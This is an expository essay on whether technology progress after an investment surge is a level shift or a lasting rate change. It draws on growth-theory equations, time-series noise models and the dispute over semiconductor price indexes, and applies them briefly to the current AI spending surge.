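# Telling level shifts from lasting rate changes in technology trends after investment surges

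## Level shifts and lasting rate changes on a logarithmic scale

Many technologies, including computer chips, solar panels, hard drives and industrial chemicals, improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, sometimes for decades, though the percentage differs between them. During an investment surge, when spending on a technology grows much faster than it used to, its performance often improves faster for some years. Progress may then return to its old pace, leaving the technology permanently ahead of where it would have been, which statisticians call a level shift. If the faster pace continues instead, that is a lasting rate change. Forecasters need to know which has happened, because technologies that gained equally during a surge can end up decades of progress apart.

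Spending alone defines a surge. If fast progress were part of the definition, spending that produced nothing would never count as a surge, and every comparison of surges with their results would be biased.

### Slope and doubling time

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage takes a constant time to double. If it starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. On an ordinary chart this looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, although the growth rate never changed. A logarithmic scale shows equal ratios as equal heights, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. Steady percentage growth is therefore a straight line, which bends only when the growth rate changes.

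Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, a study of cost records for 53 technologies, write steady improvement as

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

where p is the cost of one unit and t the time in years. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides, and writing y for the logarithm of p, gives a straight line:

y(t) = y(0) + μt

The starting level is y(0), and the slope μ is the rate of progress. The slope is negative for costs and has the same size but the opposite sign for performance per dollar. A level shift is a change in y(0), and a lasting rate change is a change in μ.

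The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the slope. Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, which implies a slope of 0.347 and yearly growth of about 41%. The slope is close to the yearly growth rate when both are small, so a slope of 0.10 means growth of 10.5% a year. The gap widens as progress gets faster, and a slope of 0.50 means growth of 65% a year.

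The costs that Farmer and Lafond collected fell at very different speeds. Transistors had a slope of 0.50, so their cost halved about every 17 months. The slope was 0.45 for memory chips (DRAM), 0.10 for solar modules and 0.02 for American milk, whose cost halved at a rate of once in 35 years.

Real cost trends are only roughly straight on a logarithmic scale. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. The cost halved a little over eleven times in 57 years, or about once every five years. Since 1980, however, it has fallen by only about 10% a year, so the earlier decline must have been nearly twice as fast. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Their sample therefore shows how improving technologies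 behave, but it is no evidence that all technologies improve. Some of its series contain clear structural breaks, dates at which the level or the slope changes, though Farmer and Lafond judged these neither large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

### Four paths after a surge

Suppose a technology has long doubled once a year, but doubles twice a year during a three-year investment surge. By the end of the surge it has doubled six times instead of three, so it is a factor of eight above its old trend line. The line on the chart can then continue in four ways.

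After a level shift, the line returns to its old slope and runs parallel to the old trend, permanently three doublings higher. After a lasting rate change, it keeps its steeper slope, and the gap above the old trend grows by another doubling every year. In a pull-forward, the surge only brings forward progress that would have happened anyway, so the line then runs flatter than the old trend until the two meet, and follows the old trend from there. A lasting slowdown begins the same way, but the line stays flatter and falls below the old trend. That could happen if the surge used up the easy improvements, or if investors who had lost money stayed away afterwards.

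The table shows the number of doublings since the start of the surge. The pull-forward and slowdown cases assume half a doubling per year after the surge.

| Path | Year 3, surge ends | Year 4 | Year 9 | Year it reaches 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no surge | 3 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Level shift | 6 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Lasting rate change | 6 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Pull-forward | 6 | 6.5 | 9 | 20 |
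| Lasting slowdown | 6 | 6.5 | 9 | 31 |

Twenty doublings is about a millionfold improvement, which takes 20 years on the old trend. With the surge, six doublings are done by year 3, leaving 14. If the rate then returns to the old one, those take 14 years and the technology arrives in year 17. If the surge's rate lasts, they take seven years and it arrives in year 10.

A level shift saves three years however far away the target is, while a lasting rate change saves half a year for each doubling needed to reach it. For a target six doublings away, both save three years, so the distinction has no practical importance. The rate change saves five years for a target ten doublings away and 20 years for one 40 doublings away.

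The technology may also keep only part of the surge's extra speed. If it keeps a quarter and settles at 1.25 doublings a year, it reaches 20 doublings a little after year 14, nearly six years sooner than on the old trend. That is about twice the time the level shift alone would save, so even a small lasting change of slope is worth detecting when the target is distant.

The four paths have the same value in the year 3 column because they follow the same line until the surge ends. An analyst in year 3 with perfect data would measure a doubling time of six months and, by extending the line, forecast the 20th doubling in year 10. If a level shift follows, that forecast is seven years too early, and she could not have known this from the series up to year 3. More precise measurement would not help, and neither would a longer surge, because each extra year would add a point that fits every path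 equally well.

The paths separate only after the surge ends, meaning that spending has stopped growing unusually fast, even if it remains high. A level shift and a lasting rate change are then one doubling apart after a year and two after two years. A pull-forward and a lasting slowdown take longer to tell apart, because in this example they coincide until year 9. Until the paths separate, choosing between them requires looking outside the series, either to a theory of how spending affects progress or to other technologies whose surges have ended.

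### Steady noise and random-walk noise

Actual measurements scatter around their trend, and the scatter comes in two kinds that have very different consequences.

Some deviations from a trend are temporary. If the technology that doubles once a year reads 4.5 doublings in year 4 instead of 4 because that year's test happens to be easy, the best forecast for year 5 is still 5. In symbols, y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t), where e(t) is the deviation in year t and does not affect later years. Statisticians call such a series trend-stationary.

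Random-walk noise accumulates. Suppose instead that in year 4 engineers find a shortcut worth half a doubling, and that all later designs build on it. The forecast rises to 5.5 doublings for year 5 and 20.5 for year 20. In the model y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t), each year's value builds on the previous year's, so the shock n(t) stays in the series permanently. Statisticians say such a series has a unit root.

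A university lecture note, *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, shows how this affects forecasts when the slope is known exactly. With steady noise, the range that should contain the future value 95% of the time is equally wide however far ahead the forecast is. With random-walk noise, the width grows with the square root of the distance, so the range for a forecast 25 years ahead is five times as wide as for one year ahead.

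Accumulated shocks are large even in a short record of a fast-improving technology. Farmer and Lafond estimate the typical yearly shock at 0.24 in natural logs for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM. If DRAM's shocks are independent from year to year, its cost will typically be about 0.66 from the projected line after three ordinary years, nearly a factor of two. A surge that made DRAM improve 50% faster for three years would have moved its cost by an extra 0.68. An observer who assumed that deviations from the line do not grow over time could easily mistake an ordinary run of good years for the effect of a surge. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also noisier.

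The choice of noise also determines whether gains are assumed to last. In a steady-noise model, the gain from an ordinary good year fades, as the gain from a pull-forward does, while in a random-walk model it remains as a small level shift. Neither kind of noise produces a lasting rate change, which requires a change in μ, but both can look like one for a few years.

The data alone cannot settle which kind of noise a series has. Economists tried at length in the 1980s to settle it for American output. Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, asked how much a surprise today should change the best forecast for the infinitely distant future. If the forecast should not change at all, the series has steady noise; otherwise it has a unit root. They pointed out that no finite record contains an observation of the infinite future, so the answer always depends on assumptions.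 Postwar output looked like a random walk in a model where growth depended on its last two values and the last two shocks, but it appeared to return to its trend line when the model included three of each. Neither the data nor economic theory gave a convincing reason to prefer one model over the other. Christiano and Eichenbaum thought "we don't know" was the right answer even for horizons as short as five years.

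Technology records are usually shorter still, often 15 or 20 yearly points, and Farmer and Lafond accept that most of theirs are much too short for unit-root tests to work. Instead, they forecast costs as if from past dates and compared the errors. The random walk gave better forecasts on average than a fixed trend line, especially over short horizons. That is a good reason to treat it as the default for technology costs, but a result pooled across many series doesn't establish how any single one behaves.

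Christiano and Eichenbaum note that a series with a unit root can contain passing shocks as well as permanent ones, and that its history alone is not enough to work out the mix. Knowing that DRAM costs follow a random walk would therefore not show how much of a particular gain will last. Both kinds of shock also lengthen the wait after a surge, because the gap between the paths for a level shift and a lasting rate change has to outgrow the scatter before a test can detect it.

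### AI in the middle of its surge

AI now poses this problem on a very large scale. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that progress has been faster since 2024 on three of the four measures it examined. This speed-up has come during a spending surge that is still under way. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

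AI has not yet reached the equivalent of year 3 in the worked example. Its faster progress may be a level shift still under way or the start of a lasting rate change, and the performance series alone cannot yet distinguish the two. The doubling time after spending growth slows should help do so.

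## What different spending paths should do to the rate of progress

Economists who study long-run growth have a theory of how spending produces progress. They developed it to explain national income but also apply it to single technologies such as computer chips. Under this theory, a technology's path after a surge depends mainly on what happens to spending, and an analyst can use the theory while the surge is still under way.

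### The idea-production equation

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed what has become the standard equation:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, such as performance per dollar, E is the research input, k is a constant, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as much research produces twice as much progress, and if λ is below 1 it produces less, because some teams make the same discoveries. The exponent β captures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. Dividing both sides by A makes this easier to see:

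rate of progress = k · E^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, the same percentage improvement takes more research as a technology gets better. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of the technology's level doubles the research needed to keep the same percentage growth rate.

Now suppose research input grows at a constant rate, g. The rate of progress can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top, E^λ, grows at λ times g, and the bottom, A^β, grows at β times the rate of progress. Setting the two equal gives

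long-run rate of progress = (λ/β) · g

If progress runs faster than (λ/β) · g, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and the rate of progress falls, while slower progress makes the rate rise. The rate therefore moves back towards (λ/β) · g, which depends on the growth of spending but not on its amount.

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, or 6–7% a year. Dividing that rate by 35%, as in the formula, gives a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. On the same assumption, β is about 3 for the American economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. A value for λ has to be assumed because steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β.

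E stands for research actually done, which can differ from money spent. If a surge mostly drives up the salaries of scarce researchers, E rises by much less than the budget. The equation leaves out any delay between spending and results.

### Five spending paths, worked through

If λ = β = 1 and research input grows at 0.5 a year in natural logs (65% a year), the long-run rate of progress is also 0.5 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months. The equation then reduces to dA/dt = k · E, so the technology level A is proportional to the total of all past research. If A starts at 1, the old path is e^(0.5t).

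Suppose spending quadruples overnight and then resumes its old growth. Everything that researchers add from then on is four times as large, but the stock they had already built is not. After t years the technology stands at 1 + 4(e^(0.5t) − 1), and dividing by the old path gives its lead:

lead over the old path = 4 − 3e^(−0.5t)

The technology is about 2.2 times its old path after one year, 3.3 times after three and 3.75 times after five. The ratio approaches 4 without reaching it, so this is a level shift. The rate of progress jumps from 0.5 to 2.0 on the first day, then falls to 0.92 after one year, 0.60 after three and 0.53 after five. By then almost all the extra speed has gone, even though spending is still four times its old path. For other values of the exponents, the ratio approaches 4^(λ/β), which is about 1.6 with the β for the American economy and 1,024 with the β for chips.

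If spending instead falls back to its old path after three years, the technology is then at 3.3 times the level it would have reached without the surge. The extra research stays in the stock, but the stock that would have existed anyway keeps growing by 65% a year, so the extra research becomes a smaller share of the total. The lead shrinks to 1.9 times two years after the cut and about 1.2 times after five. In this pull-forward, the technology never gets worse, but the old budget can improve it only slowly from its new level. Immediately after the cut, its rate of progress is 0.15 a year, a doubling time of 4.6 years.

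Of these paths, only permanently faster spending growth gives a lasting rate change. If research input starts growing at 1.0 a year instead of 0.5, the rate of progress climbs without an initial jump. It reaches 0.73 after one year and 0.95 after three, and settles at 1.0.

Actual surges often start like this third path, with spending growing unusually fast for several years, but they end in different ways. If spending growth returns to 0.5 after three years, spending stays about 4.5 times its old path and the result is another level shift. If spending instead stays flat at its peak, the result is a lasting slowdown, because the long-run rate of progress is proportional to spending growth, which is now zero.

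| Spending from year 0 | Lead in year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Rate of progress in year 8 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the old path, for good | 2.18 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.95 | 0.51 | Level shift |
| Four times the old path for three years, then back to it | 2.18 | 3.33 | 1.86 | 1.19 | 0.42 | Pull-forward |
| Growth of 1.0 a year, for good | 1.13 | 2.35 | 6.13 | 27.3 | 1.00 | Lasting rate change |
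| Growth of 1.0 for three years, then 0.5 | 1.13 | 2.35 | 3.70 | 4.31 | 0.52 | Level shift |
| Growth of 1.0 for three years, then flat | 1.13 | 2.35 | 2.51 | 1.11 | 0.17 | Lasting slowdown |

In the last row, spending stays at a record 20 times its starting value. But the old spending path would have passed that amount in year 6, and the technology drops below its old trend during year 9.

In the fourth row, one year after spending growth has returned to normal, the rate of progress is still 0.70, well above the old rate of 0.5, because the technology has not finished catching up with the higher budget. Only 57% of the eventual gain, in logs, had arrived when the surge ended. Anyone who measures this early could mistake a temporary speedup for a lasting one.

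### How long the adjustment takes

In the worked example, most of the adjustment is over within five years, but it takes longer when research input normally grows more slowly. With constant exponents, the gap between A^β and its long-run path closes at a rate of λ · g a year. When g is 0.5, the gap halves about every 17 months. When g is 0.07, as it roughly was for chips, the gap halves every ten years.

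Suppose chip research had quadrupled overnight and then kept growing by 7% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the rate of progress would still be 0.56 after ten years and 0.43 after twenty, against 0.35 on the old path. An analyst with a decade of clean data after the jump would see much faster progress throughout and could easily report a lasting rate change, although in the theory this is a level shift. A pull-forward would take just as long to recognize. If research fell back to its old path after three years, chips would then be at about 9.5 times their old trend level, and still at 3.5 times that level a decade later.

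Jones calculates how long growth in the whole economy takes to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1% a year. With β at 3, this half-life is 14 years from a starting rate of 2% and 7 years from 4%. The half-life for AI is much shorter. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use the same equation with computing power as the research input, and they estimate a half-life of months while computing power grows at its recent pace.

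Because adjustment is slow, an old trend can also be the sum of many overlapping level shifts. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. In Jones's rough accounting, 0.3 points of this come from population growth, the only lasting source of growth in his model. The rest comes from more schooling (0.5), more people in work (0.2), people moving into jobs that suit them better (0.3) and a rising share of people doing research (0.7). None of these four can rise for ever, so each raises the level of income without changing its long-run growth rate, yet together they have kept growth nearly steady for more than half a century. A steady trend before a surge therefore does not guarantee that the same rate would have continued without the surge.

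### When a step in spending lasts for good

All of this assumes that β is above zero. If it is exactly zero, the equation becomes

rate of progress = k · E^λ

and progress does not get harder as the technology improves. Economists call models with this property fully endogenous growth models, and models with a positive β semi-endogenous. The same spending now has different effects. With λ at 1, a permanent fourfold step makes progress four times as fast for good. A three-year spike leaves a permanent level shift instead of a pull-forward, because the old budget still buys the old rate of progress from the higher starting point. Steady growth in spending makes the rate of progress itself keep rising.

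Two explanations would therefore fit a lasting rate change after a surge. Either spending growth had settled at a higher rate and β was positive, or spending had merely stepped up and β was zero. If spending later stopped growing, progress would slow down under the first explanation but hold its pace under the second.

A β slightly above zero is hard to tell from zero over a short period. Chips, at 0.2, have the β closest to zero of the cases Jones reviews, and even there an 18-fold increase in research only kept progress at the same rate. If β were zero and λ were 1, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by the end.

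### What growth records show about the two theories

In the models that Paul Romer and others published around 1990, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so any policy that permanently increases that number also permanently raises growth. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested this against historical data. The number of American scientists and engineers in research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. Under the models, productivity growth should have risen about fivefold, but it showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.

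Jones also fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. Its prediction for 1987 was only about 5% too high, so nothing in those 58 years, including the huge expansion of research, appears to have permanently raised the growth rate. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts average growth at 1.75% a year for 1870–1929 and 1.95% for 1950–1994, so a constant rate is a good approximation but not exact.

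The record is less precise than the 5% suggests. In the 1995 test, average growth differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.69 to +1.88 points, so a century of data could not rule out that growth had doubled. Jones could still reject the Romer-type models because the fivefold rise they predicted lies far outside that range. The same data could not distinguish between the theories after a typical surge, where their predictions differ by much less.

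Some economists who defend lasting effects keep β at zero for each product and argue that the number of products grows along with research, so research per product stays the same, and so does growth. Jones answers with evidence from individual crops, diseases, firms and chips, where research also had to keep rising to sustain progress. This answer seems strong because it tests the claim at the level where its defenders say it holds.

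Others defend a different kind of model, the AK model, in which growth depends on the share of income that a country invests. Jones had estimated that a permanent rise in investment speeds up growth for eight to ten years at most. *A Defense of AK Growth Models* points to data going back to the 19th century, in which investment and growth rates move together over long periods and diverge only briefly. *Is there endogenous long-run growth?* uses up to 100 years of American and 160 years of British data, and usually rejects the hypothesis that policy has no lasting effect on growth when the regression includes both taxes and public capital. This evidence leaves open whether more investment in general can raise growth permanently, but it doesn't support the claim that growth is proportional to research.

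Other economists look for structural breaks in long income records and sort countries into those that kept or returned to their old trend line, those with a level shift, and those with a lasting change of slope. Ben-David and Papell (1995), in *The great wars, the great crash, and steady state growth*, searched for one break per country. One break is too few to identify a level shift that follows several years of fast growth, which requires one break when growth speeds up and another when it slows down. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, tested for all three patterns in about 139 years of data and found evidence against constant growth.

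Sobreira, Nunes and Rodrigues (2013), in *Characterizing Economic Growth Paths Based on New Structural Change Tests*, studied 23 countries from 1870 to 2008 using a method that works with either stationary or random-walk noise. They estimated the number and dates of breaks in each country's slope. They classed countries with no break as having a constant trend and countries with one break as having a change of slope. For countries with two breaks, they tested whether the last segment had the same slope as the first and whether it lay on the same line. Nine countries fitted a constant trend, six a level shift and eight a change of slope.

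Japan is the study's clearest level shift. An earlier version of the study, in Sobreira's *Three Essays on Structural Breaks* (2012), gives growth of 1.84% a year up to 1943, 4.98% until 1972 and 1.97% afterwards. But the fast growth followed wartime destruction, and rebuilding a damaged economy is different from pushing a technology beyond its previous best.

Other classifications are much weaker. Austria grew by 1.07% a year before its first break and 2.65% after its second, rates at which incomes double in 65 and 26 years. The test could not reject equal rates, so Austria counts as having a constant trend. France and the Netherlands, whose estimated growth also more than doubled, count as level shifts for the same reason. A country counts as a level shift when the test does not detect a change of slope, so noisy data make that classification more likely. Sobreira and colleagues warn against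 treating a failure to find a break as proof that there was none.

These tests have a deeper problem because they use only income. A level shift or a lasting change in slope points to one theory only if research or investment rose by a permanent step. The semi-endogenous equation also predicts a lasting change in slope when research starts growing faster for good, and a fully endogenous model predicts a level shift after a temporary spike in research or investment. Jones's comparison with the number of researchers is more informative because it includes the input, and any study of technology surges would be more informative if it did too.

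### Wright's law

Progress can come from production as well as research. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of aircraft fell with experience. The general pattern, now called Wright's law, is that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The formula is cost = c · X^(−w), where c is a constant, X is cumulative production and w sets the strength of learning. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, w is 0.32. When production has long grown at a constant rate, cost also falls at a constant rate, giving the same straight line on a log scale that steady research would.

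A burst of orders, such as a war brings, adds a fixed quantity to cumulative production, X. Suppose the burst doubles X at once, which cuts the cost by 20%. If normal production then keeps growing at 0.5 a year in logs, normal cumulative production is 12 times larger after five years. The burst now adds only 8% to it, and the cost is about 2.5% below where it would have been. The proportional gain has almost disappeared, as in a pull-forward. If normal production had stayed small, the burst would have remained a large share of cumulative production and the gain would have lasted much longer. Wright's law is a special case of the idea-production equation in which production is the input, λ is 1 and β is 1/w, or about 3 in this example. A permanent step in production therefore gives a level shift, while permanently faster growth of production gives a lasting rate change.

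### Stating a post-surge rate

A "post-surge rate" means little without a stated spending path after the surge. In the worked example, three cases share the same technology and the same three years of unusually fast spending growth. The rate of progress in year 8 is 1.00 if spending keeps growing at the surge's pace, 0.52 if it returns to its old growth rate, and 0.17 if it stays flat.

A technology's sharp slowdown after its funding collapsed is weak evidence about how another will progress if its funding keeps growing. To be useful, a record of a past surge should include both spending and performance for the years after it. An estimate of AI's future doubling time should state the spending growth it assumes.

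## Choosing and checking the performance series

In the idea-production equation, A is the level of the technology. It can't be observed directly, so analysts have to use a stand-in, such as a product's price, its score on a test, or a physical quantity like the number of transistors on a chip. These can change at different rates over the same years, so a break in one may have little to do with the technology.

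### Price, performance and dates

Many long records exist only as prices, which include the seller's profit as well as the cost of production. Suppose a firm sells a chip at twice its cost, and new competition forces the price down to 1.2 times the cost over three years. The shrinking margin lowers the natural log of the price by an extra 0.17 a year, even without technical progress. Margins cannot shrink forever, so competition alone can only produce a level shift, but during those three years its effect on the price looks the same as faster progress.

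A performance score leaves out the profit margin, but also the cost. A processor that is twice as fast and twice as expensive is an improvement in speed but not in speed per dollar. This difference may matter most during an investment surge, when buyers with bigger budgets will pay for bigger products.

Products also have several dates, including announcement, first sale and widespread use. A constant delay between them shifts the trend line sideways without affecting its slope, which changes only if the delay does. If the wait between announcement and sale grows from three months to nine over two years, those 24 months of sales cover only 18 months of announcements, so progress looks 25% slower by sale date than by announcement date.

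In 2015, Intel gave investors a forecast of transistor costs for its next generation of chips. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, kept the forecast cost and changed only the date, from 2017, when the chips were due, to 2019, when they shipped. This reduced the calculated annual decline in cost from 21% to just under 10%.

AI models pose a similar choice of dates. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), developers report most frontier scores, and independent checks follow weeks or months after release. An analyst can use the release date or the date of the independent check, but mixing the two shifts some points relative to others.

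### Chip prices from 1975 to 2004

Chip prices fell unusually fast in the late 1990s and more slowly after 2001. In *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006) asked whether these swings were more than chance, and then whether technology had caused them. They used price indexes that adjust for quality, so a better chip at the same price counts as a price drop.

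Microprocessor prices fell by 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% a year from 1994 to 2001, and about 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. In natural logs, the annual declines were 0.36, 0.99 and 0.51, so the price halved every 23 months, then every eight, then every 16. DRAM memory chip prices fell by about 28% a year over the two decades before 1994 and by 48% a year from 1994 to 2001. Prices for integrated circuits as a whole fell by 22.5% a year, then by roughly double that, then by about 28%.

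The three economists could not rule out random-walk noise in any of these series, so they tested the changes in the logarithm of price, Δy, instead of its level:

Δy(t) = a + b · I(t) + c · Δy(t−1) + error

I(t) is 0 before a candidate break date and 1 after it, so b measures how much the rate of price change shifted. The test repeats this regression for every possible date and allows at most two breaks. Microprocessor prices broke in the second quarter of 1994 and the fourth quarter of 2001, both at the 5% significance level. DRAM prices broke in the fourth quarter of 1995 at the 5% level and in the fourth quarter of 2001 only at the 10% level. The index for all integrated circuits showed one break, in 1995, at the 10% level.

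Aizcorbe and colleagues then split the price of a transistor into cost and markup (price divided by cost), using Intel's accounts for microprocessors and those of Micron, the largest American DRAM maker, for memory. Micron's cost per transistor fell by nearly 25% a year from 1990 to 1995 and almost twice as fast from 1995 to 2001. The decline in DRAM prices sped up more, from 15% a year to nearly 54%, because the markup rose in the first period and shrank in the second. In natural logs, prices fell nearly five times as fast in the second period as in the first, and costs a little over twice as fast.

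For microprocessors, by contrast, Intel's cost per transistor did not fall appreciably faster after 1994, but the chips improved in ways that a transistor count does not measure, such as on-chip memory and faster connections to other parts of the computer. After 2001, markups recovered and costs fell more slowly for both kinds of chip. For microprocessors, the markup explains more of the slowdown if the dividing line is 2001, and cost explains more if it is 2000.

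A slower fall in average cost can also come from a change in product mix or lower volumes, so Aizcorbe and colleagues looked for direct evidence on technology. The industry measures its pace by the time it needs to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%. New manufacturing processes did this about every three years until 1993 and about every two years from 1993 to 2005, without slowing after 2001. Intel also supplied its production cost per transistor for leading-edge processors, which fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. Aizcorbe and colleagues concluded that technological progress sped up sometime between 1993 and 1998, though by less than one would infer from prices, and that it did not slow down in 2001.

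The conclusion therefore depends on which series is used. Prices show a burst of progress that had largely ended by 2004 and left chips well ahead of their old trend, which looks like a level shift. Feature size shrank at 0.12 a year in natural logs before the break and 0.18 after it, and it was still shrinking at the faster rate in 2005, which looks like a lasting rate change.

### The dispute over prices after 2004

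The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Producer Price Index is the main official measure of American chip prices. For microprocessors, it long used the matched-model method, which averages the price changes of individual models from one period to the next. As Byrne, Hamins-Puertolas and Harnish (2024) explain in *Direct Volume Measures for Semiconductors*, this method works only if existing models get cheaper when better-value ones arrive. If Intel launches a chip twice as fast as an existing $300 chip for the same price, and leaves the old chip at $300, buyers can get twice the speed per dollar but the index records no change.

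Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel had started to behave almost exactly like this. It cut the list price of every desktop processor launched in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters, but did so for only about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012. They replaced the official method with a hedonic index, which uses a regression to separate changes in price from changes in quality. For each pair of neighbouring years they estimated

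ln(price) = a + b · ln(performance) + d · D

where D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, so d is the price change that performance does not explain. They measured performance with SPEC, an industry-standard set of speed tests. They also used only each model's first four quarters of prices, in case Intel was giving unpublished discounts on older chips.

| Average yearly change in microprocessor prices | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
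|---|---|---|---|
| Producer Price Index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic index using SPEC scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic index using chip characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The third row comes from the same study and replaces the SPEC score with technical features such as clock speed and number of cores. Byrne and colleagues reject this version because it implies that chips did not improve from 2010 to 2013, while SPEC scores kept rising. Clock speeds stopped climbing after 2004 because faster chips overheated, and Intel raised performance in other ways.

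Another of their arguments does not rely on regression. Average SPEC performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, and the average list price of newly launched chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Chips that become faster and cheaper cannot have a constant quality-adjusted price. If list prices fell evenly, dividing price by performance gives a decline of about 31% a year after 2004, compared with 37% a year from 2000 to 2004. The decline in this ratio slowed a little, which puts it between the official index and the preferred hedonic one.

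Flamm argues that the slowdown is real and large. His hedonic price index for Intel desktop processors, which uses about a dozen characteristics, fell about 50% a year from December 2001 to April 2004. It then fell 10% a year until January 2006, 35% until January 2009, 13% until November 2010, and 3.5% until July 2014.

He attributes the rival result to omitted variables. A chip's price depends on what buyers will pay and what the chip costs to make, but a performance score captures at most what buyers will pay. He simulated a market in which the true quality-adjusted price fell by $10. A regression with the right characteristics estimated the fall correctly, while one that used only speed estimated a fall of $75.

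The error arises because some simulated chips had an extra feature that added little speed but a lot of cost. Faster chips therefore cost more partly because of this feature, and the regression estimated the price of a unit of speed at $4.13 instead of $4.00. All chips became 500 units faster between the two periods, so the regression predicted prices $65 too high in the second period. The gap between predicted and actual prices then appeared as a price cut.

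The regressions of Byrne and colleagues could have the same problem. After 2005 their estimates of b lie between 2.1 and 2.9, so a chip with 10% more performance sells for 22–32% more. Their index therefore gives each year's performance gain more than double weight, which largely explains why it falls faster than the simple ratio. The simulation shows that such a bias can exist, but the size of the simulated bias depends on numbers Flamm invented.

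*A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors* (Sawyer and So, 2018) examined the dispute for the Bureau of Labor Statistics using actual prices. Flamm reports that an earlier version reproduced the fast decline using SPEC scores alone. Statistical tests then rejected leaving out the other characteristics, and including them made the decline much slower. The Bureau has since adopted a model for desktop processors that can include both a benchmark score and characteristics. In one published estimate, the numbers of cores and threads had clear effects on price, while the effect of the score was indistinguishable from zero. That estimate is weak evidence about the years in dispute because it uses 81 observations from a single quarter and the variables are closely related.

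Flamm also compared list prices with internet retail prices for 163 processor models from 2000 to 2010 and found no change in their relationship after 2006. This counts against growing hidden discounts, but it does not measure what Intel charged its largest customers, and the data end before most of the 2009–2013 period. His evidence from other chips is stronger because it does not depend on Intel's list prices. South Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and rose by 2% a year from 2011 to 2016.

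Byrne and colleagues argue convincingly that the official index fell too slowly, as does Flamm that progress slowed. Progress most likely did slow, but considerably less than the official decline of 6% a year suggests. The size of the slowdown remains uncertain because, as Adams and Sawyer (2024) observe in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, microprocessor prices now change mostly when new models replace old ones. Estimates therefore depend mostly on the method of adjusting for quality. Compared with the 30% yearly decline before 1994, a fall of 6% a year would mean a lasting slowdown after the 1990s boom, while a fall of 42% would mean a lasting acceleration.

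### Series made of record-holders

An average over all products changes when the product mix does, even if no product improves. Aizcorbe and colleagues therefore valued Intel's separate figures for leading-edge chips. A frontier series keeps only results that beat all earlier ones, which suits questions about what is possible but distorts tests for breaks.

A frontier series is flat between records and jumps at each new one. If an analyst fills in the flat months, six records over five years become 60 monthly points, and a test that treats them as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty. When records arrive about every eight months, the last few months of the series will also usually be flat, which can look like a slowdown.

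A frontier series tracks the best result to date, so it cannot fall, and an isolated fluke has the same shape as a pull-forward. Suppose a technology doubles once a year and one lucky result lands a full doubling above the trend. In a series of all products, the next year's result returns to the trend. The frontier series stays flat for a year until the trend catches up, or for seven years if the technology doubles only every seven.

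The number of competitors also affects a frontier series. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that the best of several random walks tends to rise even when none has any upward drift. This selection effect grows quickly and then flattens, with half of it occurring in the first quarter of the period. A frontier series for a new field can therefore appear to slow down when nobody's rate of progress has changed.

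The effect can be large. Suppose independent developers share the same trend and each has yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.24 in natural logs, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for transistors. After four years, the best of two developers will on average be 0.27 ahead of the typical developer, and the best of ten will be 0.74 ahead. A surge that funds ten developers instead of two would therefore leave the frontier about 60% higher. Buyers benefit from that gain, but it comes from having more attempts to choose from and is not evidence that each developer is progressing faster.

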